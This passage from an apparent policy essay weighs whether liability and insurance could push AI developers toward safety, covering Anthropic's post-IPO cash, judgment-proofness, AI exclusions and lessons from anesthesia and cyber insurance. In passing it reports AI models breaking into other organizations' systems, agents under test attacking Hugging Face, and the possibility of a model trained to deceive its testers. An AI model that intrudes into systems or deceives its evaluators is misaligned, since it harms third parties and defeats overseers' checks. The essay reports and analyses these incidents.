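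The same gap affects whether a company takes on a dangerous project at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, a developer with $20 billion might train a model that would earn $1 billion but have a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The average harm would be $2 billion, twice the earnings, but the developer would expect to pay only $0.2 billion.

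These figures assume strict liability. Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care then pays nothing even if an accident happens. Without the precaution, the $20 billion company has a 2% chance each year of losing everything, an average loss of $0.4 billion. Under negligence, the precaution is worth that full $0.4 billion to the company because it would owe nothing after taking it. A company with $50 billion would have enough at stake to spend $1 billion on the precaution.

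But the company has to know what a court will count as reasonable care, which is harder for AI developers than it was for anesthesiologists. The advantage also shrinks if victims must prove that the precaution would have prevented their particular accident. In this example, half of the catastrophes would have happened even with the precaution. If courts could identify those and excuse the company, the precaution would again be worth only $0.2 billion to the company.

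Judgment-proof companies also have less reason to buy insurance. Shavell points out that if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. For the $20 billion company facing a $200 billion loss, the share would be 90%.

Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one of drilling companies, that found strong evidence of this effect. But the owner of a small drilling firm can close it and avoid the cleanup without losing much, while the owners of a large AI developer would lose a very valuable business by doing the same.

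Trout also mentions an opposing effect. If a disaster bankrupts a company, its remaining money goes to the victims, so the owners lose whatever they saved by spending less on prevention. With a 2% chance of such a disaster, each dollar spent on prevention costs the owners about 98 cents. This discount is too small to matter for rare catastrophes.

### Trout's estimate of who could pay

Trout asked in 2025 whether frontier AI developers were judgment-proof. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the research. He worked from the most that commercial insurers could plausibly cover, rather than from an estimate of the harm an AI system might do. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, were in the low billions of dollars, and a company with several such policies might have cover in the low tens of billions. He took $20 billion as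 the ceiling and asked which developers could pay a judgment of that size.

Trout concluded that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could pay the damages. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the startups probably could not, because most of their value lay in algorithms, brands and staff. Creditors can't easily sell a half-finished algorithm, and staff can leave, especially in California, where agreements not to join a competitor are void. He put Mistral's annualized revenue at about $30 million and Cohere's at about $100 million. Anthropic's was about $2 billion, and he thought it was the startup most likely to survive by raising more money.

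He was unsure whether OpenAI could pay. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before, on revenue of $3.7 billion. It probably didn't have $20 billion in cash to spare. Its investors might have supplied the money, or they might have tried to sell their shares and pushed the company into bankruptcy.

Trout considered Elon Musk's company xAI much safer financially than its small revenue suggested, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. This may be too generous, because shareholders generally don't have to pay a company's debts. Musk's fortune would have helped victims only if he chose to put more of it into xAI. Courts also usually treat a subsidiary as a separate company, so if a large technology group's subsidiary built the model, victims might need legal grounds to collect from the parent. The parent might pay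 anyway to protect its business.

The choice of $20 billion matters more than these details. The figure is based on what insurers can cover rather than on how much damage an AI system could do. A developer that could pay $20 billion might still be unable to pay the damages from a $200 billion catastrophe.

### What the developers had by late 2026

Trout's figures were soon out of date. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts, so it is the easiest startup to check. People often confuse its valuation, its revenue and the money it could use to pay claims.

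The valuation is what investors think the company's shares are worth. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. Most of that value is a forecast of future profits, which the company can't pay to a victim.

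*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion from customers, before expenses, in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Most of that money went on computing and other costs. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026) explains that $94.3 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly because the company's own valuation had risen. That part of the loss didn't reduce its cash.

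Cash and investments are the best guide to what Anthropic could pay quickly. On June 30 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves. The public share sale and a $26 billion private one then brought Anthropic's cash to about $230 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That is more than eleven times the judgment Trout considered.

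Anthropic has also promised much of this money to suppliers. A News puts its computing commitments at about $895.4 billion, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. According to the prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), payments to one supplier, SpaceXAI, would reach about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic can meet these bills from revenue while its business is growing, but after a catastrophe it might lose customers and still owe the payments.

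If Anthropic went bankrupt, victims would usually have to share what was left with its other unsecured creditors. Suppose it had $230 billion, owed victims $300 billion, and owed suppliers $100 billion for broken contracts. Each creditor would get 57.5 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive $172.5 billion. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would collect from those assets first, which could leave less for everyone else.

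Lawsuits are also slow. If a case over an AI catastrophe took as long as the anesthesia claims, Anthropic could spend most of its $230 billion on data centers and chips before the case ended. Plaintiffs collect from what a company has at the end of the case, which may be much more or less than it had at the time of the accident.

The other developers' finances are harder to judge. OpenAI is still private, and The Paypers reports that it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had told investors its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to one source. Neither figure shows how much cash it has, and Mint notes that its losses had deepened. xAI's business is now part of SpaceX, which Moran says raised $85.7 billion in June. OpenAI and SpaceX could probably each pay $20 billion, but the evidence for OpenAI is weaker because its figures come from a company trying to attract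 investors.

The developers also depend on one another. Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's largest shareholders and sell it computing power, and SpaceXAI both supplies it and competes with it. A disaster at one company could therefore cut the others' share prices and revenue. If two companies' models harmed someone, both companies might be less able to pay damages at the same time.

### Harms of about $1 billion

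Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX could all pay $1 billion, the damage threshold in SB 53, but many smaller developers, such as the bankrupt Character.AI, could not.

A copyright case gives some evidence of how a developer copes with a loss of this size. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest to authors who accused it of infringing the copyright in books it used for training. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026) reports that a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't cover the full amount, so it bore part of the loss itself.

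The settlement equaled 60% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025, but less than 5% of its revenue for the same months of 2026. A loss that would have been serious in 2025 was easy to pay a year later. For damages of $1 billion, then, the largest developers are in roughly the position of an insured hospital, because they can pay and the payment is large enough to show up in their accounts.

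But the case was an easy test of Anthropic's ability to pay. Anthropic negotiated the amount, paid in installments, and was raising huge sums from investors throughout. The plaintiffs presumably considered what it could afford, so the settlement doesn't show that it could have paid whatever a jury might have awarded. Anthropic's product also hadn't just killed anyone. Deaths would have made investors and customers more nervous. Copyright suits from music publishers, Canadian authors and news organizations are still pending, and the prospectus doesn't estimate what they could cost.

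Damages may also be hard to collect from some developers that have the money to pay. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where people were hurt. For example, an American family could win a case against a Chinese developer and have no practical way to collect.

### Harms of $20 billion or more

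If damages were $20 billion, Trout's division between large groups and startups would still hold, but Anthropic now belongs with the large groups. It could pay from cash and have about $210 billion left. Google could also pay, and SpaceX and OpenAI probably could, perhaps by raising more money. Smaller companies like Mistral and Cohere would almost certainly fail unless their finances have improved enormously since 2025.

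The largest developers would have enough money to pay for a loss as large as that of September 11, which was $32.5 billion. If an AI system helped cause such a loss, the main obstacles to recovering damages would be proving causation and negligence.

Developers would struggle more to pay damages of several hundred billion dollars, the scale Amodei feared from a swarm of agents. A $300 billion judgment would exceed Anthropic's cash by about $70 billion, even if the company paid nobody else. Alphabet might be able to pay over several years from its profits and asset sales. OpenAI would need investors to supply most of the money.

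Whether investors would provide the money to pay the damages depends on what the business was still worth after the accident. Suppose Anthropic owed $300 billion in damages, and its business, including its cash, would be worth $600 billion without that debt. New investors could put in enough to cover the damages and still own part of a valuable company, or a bankruptcy court could give the victims shares. But if customers had left and the government had stopped the company from training models, the business might be worth little more than its cash. A high valuation before the accident is therefore a poor guide to what victims would get.

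A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by *Hindustan Times* likewise says that the biggest developers can cover many liabilities but that a major incident could use up their financial reserves. Insurance probably wouldn't pay for the rest. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by *The National Law Review*, says that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

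Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. If courts awarded only $1 million for each death, the total would be $1 trillion, more than four times Anthropic's cash. Weil argues that a company facing a loss larger than it can pay has no further financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

Some harms are so large that victims couldn't collect damages however rich the developer was. Nobody could sue over human extinction, as Weil notes, and a disaster well short of that could leave too few working courts, banks and government offices to decide a case or enforce a judgment. A developer's staff and shareholders would have a strong reason to avoid such a disaster even without tort law, because they would be among the victims.

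### Whether more money would make developers more careful

Weil treats the judgment-proof problem as central. He thinks developers need to treat catastrophic risks as threats to their own finances, but ordinary damages can't make them do so when a catastrophe would cost more than they could ever pay. He proposes making them pay extra damages when a smaller accident shows that they had risked a larger one.

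Trout once agreed that judgment-proofness was the main problem. To his surprise, he now thinks that competition and overconfidence distort developers' decisions at least as much. In his view, companies race for market share because their leaders believe the winner may decide humanity's future. They do a good deal of the safety work that makes products more reliable, because it helps them win. Work to prevent rare catastrophes brings no such advantage, and a startup that falls behind while doing it may not survive.

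He points to reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and to OpenAI closing its team that worked on controlling superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should get more priority. The survey suggests developers spend too little on safety, but it doesn't show that competition is the reason.

Overconfidence can also affect the industry even if most companies judge the risks well. Suppose five developers each estimate the danger of releasing a similar model, and each releases it if its estimate is low enough. The company with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release the model and the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the prize.

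In the earlier example, a company that could pay the full $200 billion in damages would value the one-percentage-point cut in risk at $2 billion a year, as society does, unless something else distorted its judgment.

- If the company's leaders believed that the precaution reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, they would value it at $0.2 billion. Their overconfidence would do as much damage as having only $20 billion in assets.
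- If an overconfident company also had only $20 billion, it would value the precaution at just $0.02 billion, or 1% of its real worth.
- If the precaution delayed a release and cost the company $5 billion in sales, even a rich and well-informed company would refuse it. Most of those sales might go to a rival, in which case society would lose much less than $5 billion.

So a company that can pay the damages may still take too little care. The $5 billion case supports Trout, because extra assets would not change the decision. But it doesn't show that racing generally matters more than judgment-proofness. That depends on how large the loss is compared with the company's assets, and how much business the company would lose by delaying.

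Trout's instinct is that Altman and Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident.

He may be right about their motives. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, although a separate trust can choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' beliefs about AI could therefore affect the company's decisions more than ordinary shareholders' fear of a lawsuit. Mowshowitz, who read the full filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it presents using AI to build better AI as essential to keeping up with rivals. He concludes that Anthropic won't slow down substantially unless the rest of the industry does. This is the kind of pressure Trout describes, and more cash doesn't remove it.

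But Trout's thought experiment leaves out that a rule requiring companies to hold $80 billion would have changed what they could do, even if it didn't change what their leaders wanted. In 2025 OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so having to keep $80 billion unspent would have forced it to raise far more money or train fewer models. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that such rules can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out companies with few assets, including some whose work would be worthwhile.

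Anthropic's new wealth is a rough test of the same idea. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei said the share sale "strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". The company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when it had less money, and postponed its next large training run in November, when it had much more. But the company's models had broken into other organizations' systems in the meantime, and Amodei had publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. Either of those could explain the delay without the extra money.

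A company's cash also understates what it has at stake. Shareholders who own a $1.3 trillion business could lose all of it in a catastrophe, even if victims could collect only $230 billion. In the worked example, A should arguably be everything the owners could lose, and a developer worth $1.3 trillion would then have reason to pay for the $1 billion precaution. This makes the largest developers less judgment-proof than a comparison of cash and damages suggests. But much of their incentive then comes from the fear of losing customers and investors, a fear they would have even without lawsuits.

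Trout and Weil therefore disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. For a $20 billion loss, Trout's argument is stronger in late 2026 than when he made it, at least for the biggest companies. Weil is right about a $1 trillion loss, because no developer could pay it from cash and the accident might destroy whatever else the company was worth. For losses between these amounts, whether the developer could pay depends on which developer it is and how well its business survives the accident.

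A wealthy developer also depends less on insurers. A single claim could ruin an anesthesiologist who had lost malpractice cover, so an insurer's safety advice was hard to ignore. Anthropic has enough cash to pay a $1 billion claim every year for 200 years. It might still want insurance to reassure customers and investors, but it could stay in business without it.

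## Whether insurers would enforce safety rather than withdraw

An insurer that loses money on a group of customers can press them to become safer, as CRICO did with Harvard's anesthesiologists, or it can stop covering them. Under the fifth premise, the liability and insurance route works only if enough insurers keep offering coverage and demand precautions.

### What an insurer can do with a risk

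Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million injury, and a precaution costing $300,000 a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the precaution saves the company an average of $500,000 a year, so it is worth buying. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it saves the company nothing. The insurer can respond in several ways:

- **Price by conduct.** The insurer takes $400,000 off the premium of customers who adopt the precaution. The customer and the insurer each end up $100,000 better off.
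- **Set a condition.** It covers only customers who adopt the precaution.
- **Inspect.** It checks that customers are really using the precaution, and may refuse to pay a claim if they aren't.
- **Cap the payout.** With a policy limit of $10 million, the company would pay the other $40 million itself. The precaution then saves it $400,000 a year and is worth buying again.
- **Exclude the risk.** The company bears the whole loss, as it did before it had insurance.
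- **Help the customer avoid liability.** If $200,000 spent on lawyers would halve a victim's chance of winning, the insurer saves the same $500,000 for less money, but just as many people get hurt.

An insurance exclusion doesn't make a company careless if the company can pay for its own accidents. But an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to study it or to tell customers which precautions work. It also has no reason to offer the discounts, set the conditions or carry out the inspections that could make a company more careful than liability alone would.

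### Discounts and conditions for anesthesiologists

*Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) described insurers in eight states that charged anesthesiologists less if they followed monitoring rules. The physician-owned Kansas Medical Mutual Insurance Company gave a 25% discount to those who agreed to follow the national standards. The Texas Medical Liability Trust began with a 6% discount in 1987 and later raised it to 25%. Louisiana's medical mutual went further in 1990 by requiring its anesthesiologists to use pulse oximeters, and took 20% off their premiums in return.

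In 1987, the Joint Underwriting Association, a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts, agreed with the state's anesthesiologists to charge lower premiums to those who followed the national standards and also used oximetry and, where appropriate, capnography. By July 1988, the premium for one common type of policy had fallen from $24,268 to about $16,200 for participants. At the prices Ream gave, that saving of about $8,100 a year would have paid for an oximeter and a capnograph in about fifteen months, although the hospital usually bought the equipment while the doctor got the discount. The insurer was rewarding oximetry more than two years before the profession made it compulsory.

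The insurers seem to have checked compliance mostly through records. Alabama's Mutual Insurance gave a 20% credit to anesthesiologists who agreed to use both monitors and to document that they had. The Massachusetts insurer investigated claims for injuries caused by lack of oxygen and noted which monitors the anesthesiologist had used. An anesthesiologist who took the discount but left the monitor off risked being found out if a patient filed such a claim.

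Claims fell sharply in Massachusetts, but it is less certain how much the insurer's discounts changed anesthesiologists' practice. The insurer had received six to eight claims a year for oxygen-related injuries since 1975. At that rate it should have received 13 to 17 between January 1988 and February 1990, but it received two. Some of the drop probably came from monitoring that had started before the agreement, because patients often take a year or more to sue. Careful anesthesiologists may also have been the first to sign up. A Colorado insurer reported fewer claims too, although it issued guidelines without offering a discount for following them. Turpin worked for the American Society of Anesthesiologists, whose members stood to save money if other insurers copied the discounts.

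Harvard's insurer later used a discount to encourage training. In his letter to PSQH, Cooper wrote that anesthesiologists who took part in simulated emergencies and some shorter activities paid 35% less for coverage than those who didn't.

### Why doctors' insurers had the knowledge and the motive

Many of these insurers belonged to doctors or specialized in covering them, which probably explains much of their behavior. They saw the same few kinds of accident repeatedly, and had physicians who could read a case file and tell which precaution was missing. A general insurer that covered a few anesthesiologists alongside shops and trucking firms would have learned much less from its claims.

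Doctor ownership also gave these insurers a reason to act on what they knew. The doctors who owned an insurer could pay lower premiums if claims fell. The insurer could hardly respond to rising claims by dropping anesthesia, because some of its owners were anesthesiologists who needed coverage. Alabama's insurer covered about 90% of the anesthesiologists outside the state's university hospital, so it would collect most of the savings from any improvement in anesthesia safety in the state.

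Physician ownership wasn't essential, since the state controlled the insurer in Massachusetts. But that insurer was an association set up to provide cover that was otherwise unavailable, so it couldn't easily stop covering anesthesiologists either.

### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

AI developers buy the same kinds of business insurance as other technology companies, including general liability for injuries and property damage, errors-and-omissions for faulty services, and cyber cover. Trout found in 2025 that very few of these policies mentioned AI. Insurers call this silent cover because AI losses are neither explicitly included nor excluded. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, so an insurer with silent cover may owe money for a risk it never priced. The broker Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to the *Wall Street Journal*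 report carried by Hindustan Times. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when customers worry about unclear policies.

Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. One narrower form removes cover only for that last category, and the other removes it for injury and damage caused by products or finished work. If an insurer added the broadest form to a developer's general liability policy, the policy would probably stop covering deaths attributed to the developer's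 chatbot.

Many insurers have filed to use these forms. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 generative-AI exclusion records in 49 states and the District of Columbia through July 31, 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Trades Coverage may profit if contractors fear losing cover, but others can check its count against the public filings. AIG, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed by April to use the ISO forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

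That headline overstates what the count shows, because a filing only lets an insurer use an exclusion in a state, and one filing might apply to thousands of policies or to none. AIG told the *Wall Street Journal* that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically and told a regulator that it had no plans to use the exclusions right away, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler thought the filings would lead to wider use but said nobody yet knew how far individual insurers would go. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited.

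Most of the filings are also for policies sold to small businesses, such as a builder who uses ChatGPT to estimate costs. They show that insurers want the option not to cover AI risk, but not whether those insurers would refuse to cover Anthropic.

Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so this is partly bargaining, but an insurer that expects to lose customers over an exclusion may decide not to use it.

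### How much cover a developer can buy

Developers can buy some insurance, but very little compared with the harms people fear. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a source cited in Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. Kevin Kalinich, an Aon executive, said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Both men sell into this market and may gain from describing cover as scarce, but their figures are consistent with OpenAI's reported cover.

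Anthropic's prospectus warns that the insurance industry may lack the expertise and capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also says, as quoted by The National Law Review, that Anthropic may be unable to get insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because investors may sue over one they left out. The warning therefore doesn't show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophic incident is likely.

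But the warning about capacity is plausible. Trout puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which they need for hurricanes, car crashes and their other risks. A $300 billion AI loss would use up more than a quarter of it. Insurers would not risk that much on one customer. OpenAI's reported $300 million would cover a thousandth of the loss.

Developers' existing insurance may not cover a catastrophe. Trout says that current policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If a state used an AI system to shut down a power grid, the developer's insurers could probably refuse to pay under both the war and infrastructure exclusions.

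### Policies written specifically for AI

A smaller group of insurers sells cover that names AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 14 such products and policy additions. The oldest is Munich Re's aiSure, which since 2018 has insured against a model performing worse than promised. A Munich Re spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's cover for AI errors has limits of up to $50 million. Armilla, whose policies have backing from the Lloyd's of London market, started selling cover for AI liability in April 2025, and Testudo followed in January 2026. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, including marketing, and warn that an actual policy may cover less.

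These insurers do use some of the tools that anesthesia insurers used:

- Armilla requires ongoing assessments of the quality of the model, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.
- Other underwriters ask for model cards, which summarize what a model can do and where it fails, and for the results of safety evaluations. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with an insurance lawyer, warns that a company's answers can become promises, and that an insurer may refuse a claim if one turns out to be untrue.
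- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, combines insurance with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and with audits against it.

An insurer could use these tools to hold a developer to its own safety framework. If a developer told its insurer that it tested whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, then skipped a test, it could lose its cover for any resulting attack. The insurer wouldn't have to show that other developers ran the same test, so it could avoid some of the arguments about industry custom that a court would face.

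But the products seem designed mainly for businesses that use or sell AI applications. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain. A frontier developer replaces its models every few months, its customers use them for almost anything, and Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that developers can't fully control what a model does. AIUC-1 is similarly limited because it is a standard for agents that businesses buy. It may make those agents more reliable, but the attack on Hugging Face came from agents OpenAI was still testing.

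Insurance premiums are also too small for discounts to influence the biggest developers. Suppose Anthropic bought $50 million of cover at a premium of 5%, or $2.5 million a year. A 25% discount, like the one in Kansas, would save it $625,000, which is about 0.002% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. By contrast, the Massachusetts discount cut one of an anesthesiologist's main expenses by a third.

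According to the *Wall Street Journal*, a developer might also want a small policy because it shows regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the technology and is willing to risk money on it. A developer might accept a demanding inspection to provide that reassurance, even if the premium were trivial. How demanding the inspection is would then depend on how closely investors check what the insurer examined.

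Insurers may have more influence over executives than over the company. Directors-and-officers insurance protects executives who are sued personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to pay under this cover if staff had reported a safety problem internally. An executive might worry about this more than about the company's premium. But the risk of losing cover could also give executives a reason to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

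### What happened with cyber insurance

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. As Trout summarizes the debate, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers do much of what a regulator does, because they must judge which precautions are worthwhile and check whether customers take them. They cite insurers that enforced private safety codes, paid for research and even lobbied for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful, citing insurers that undercharged for risk to win business, or that encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

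Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied this skepticism to AI by studying cyber insurance, which also covers a fast-changing technology. They found four problems that they expect to recur with AI.

**Insurers had poor data.** Most companies didn't have to report cyberattacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Early policies mainly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to disclose those. Once insurers had built up their own claims records, attackers changed tactics, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Trout answers that insurers can test AI systems cheaply by attacking them, which nobody could do to a working nuclear plant.

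Cyber insurers couldn't tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, such as whether a company had configured its encryption properly. They often based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security might pay the same as before. Brokers and clients also pressed them to keep assessments light, and a demanding insurer could lose business to an easier one. Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved, because many now scan their customers' systems continuously with help from the big cloud providers.

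That improvement may be hard to repeat with AI developers. Automated scans can find an unpatched server, but they can't show whether a developer is training a model to deceive its testers. An insurer would need access like METR's at Anthropic, and the developer would have to agree to it.

**Cyber insurers didn't know which safeguards worked.** A claim file should have shown which safeguards a company had in place when an attack succeeded. But the lawyers whom insurers hired to manage the response sometimes kept that information out of the record because a victim might use it in court. CRICO, by contrast, opened its closed claims to a committee of anesthesiologists. Trout admits that insurers sometimes find lawyers a safer investment than safety, and he thinks only changes in the law can fix this. He also notes that cyber insurers eventually agreed to require certain controls, such as a second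 proof of identity at login. This was a success, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers had by then been trying to collect and assess the relevant data for more than two decades.

**Losses could arrive all at once.** Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will almost never see more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough. If all 10,000 businesses instead use the same AI model, and it has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them together, the average annual loss is still $100 million. But the insurer now faces a single $10 billion loss about once a century, and needs roughly 77 times as much money available to survive it.

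Businesses depend on a few models, which Leung and colleagues consider the clearest new problem for AI insurers. Kalinich said insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at a single company but couldn't price thousands of claims caused by one upstream failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers. Anesthesia insurers didn't have this problem, because one patient's misplaced breathing tube didn't make the next patient's more likely.

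Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers facing these problems tend to help customers limit their liability without reducing harm. They accept that insurers could handle some AI risks well, such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. Their argument is therefore weaker for AI products that cause accidents like these.

### Whether insurers work harder on large risks

Trout agrees that insurers often fail and tries to identify when they succeed. In his framework, insurance reduces harm only if the care insurers induce outweighs the moral hazard they create. If customers were already taking the right amount of care, insurance could only make them more careless. It can help when something such as competition, overconfidence or a lack of assets has already led customers to take too little care.

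Fire insurance is one of his examples. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves on claims from every house the brick protects, so it will pay more than the homeowner would to prevent a fire. Safety research at AI companies is similar because the company that pays for it shares the benefits with its rivals. An insurer covering all of them would gain from research that none of them wants to fund alone.

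Trout sees the most potential for insurance to improve safety in catastrophic risks, where Schwarcz and Wolff see one of the greatest difficulties. Competition already pushes companies to make their products reliable, but it does much less to prevent rare disasters. An insurer that could lose billions of dollars in one disaster can't rely on other customers' premiums to cover the loss, so it has to study the risk, monitor the customer and insist on safeguards, as nuclear insurers do.

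Both sides could be right, because Trout describes insurers that have already accepted a catastrophic risk, while Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that many insurers will accept one. Trout himself says that insurers don't want to cover AI catastrophes and that merely alerting them to the danger would lead them to write new exclusions. His employer would benefit from a larger market, but he doesn't claim that the current one works.

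The anesthesia evidence fits this reading, since insurers whose owners needed cover stayed and demanded precautions. But they faced claims of a few hundred thousand dollars each, so their success doesn't show that any insurer would stay for a risk of $20 billion.

### Customers that can do without insurance

The market for insuring frontier developers is small, with perhaps five or six large customers. One advantage is that an insurer could afford to keep experts at each developer, whereas an insurer with thousands of customers has to rely on questionnaires.

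Almost everything else about such a market weakens the insurer. It can't spread the risk, because similar models may fail in similar ways. It also has little bargaining power. Louisiana's insurer could make oximeters compulsory because anesthesiologists needed malpractice cover from someone, and it could do without one who refused. If an insurer with five developers as clients told one to delay a model, that developer could leave and pay for its own accidents, and the insurer would lose a fifth of its business. The richest developers, such as Anthropic, have enough cash to pay for any loss that insurers are willing to cover.

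Developers also know far more about their models than an insurer does. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found that businesses were more interested in AI insurance if they used generative AI heavily or had experienced a serious incident. If this adverse selection happened among frontier developers, the developer with the most worrying test results would be the most eager to buy, while careful developers would find the premium too high and cover their own losses instead.

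Large companies often insure themselves through a captive, an insurer they own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-era liabilities, according to the *Financial Times*, and OpenAI has discussed setting one up. CRICO was also a captive, but it covered many hospitals and departments. When anesthesiologists caused more than their share of the losses, the rest of the Harvard system was paying for them and had a reason to object. A captive with a single owner has no other members to object. If Google's captive charged Google more for a risky model, the money would stay within Google. Setting the premium might still make managers quantify the risk, but they could overrule the captive whenever they disliked the result.

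CRICO was closer to what Trout recommends, a mutual insurer owned jointly by the developers. He argues that mutuals have the best record of combining reliable cover with effective oversight, and that they are more independent than single-owner captives because no one member controls the board. If five developers formed a mutual with equal shares and one of them caused $10 billion in damage, each would bear $2 billion of the loss, so the other four would have a strong reason to prevent a careless test.

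The careless developer, however, would also bear only $2 billion of the loss instead of $10 billion. Sharing the loss makes each member less careful unless the others police it. That would require rivals to inspect one another's unreleased models, whereas doctors in Kansas competed much less fiercely and had fewer secrets. With only five members, two or three could protect each other from strict rules, and the richest could leave. A disaster might also lower the value of all five at once, just when the mutual needed money from them. Trout expects the largest companies to choose captives if nobody intervenes. No frontier developer had announced a mutual by early December 2026.

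Schwarcz and Wolff's description therefore fits the largest developers better for now. These developers can buy only small policies and can ignore the insurers' conditions, and insurers can protect themselves more easily by excluding the risk than by enforcing safety. Trout's description could fit them only if the owners of a mutual, or the government, kept the insurer from leaving and the developers from opting out.

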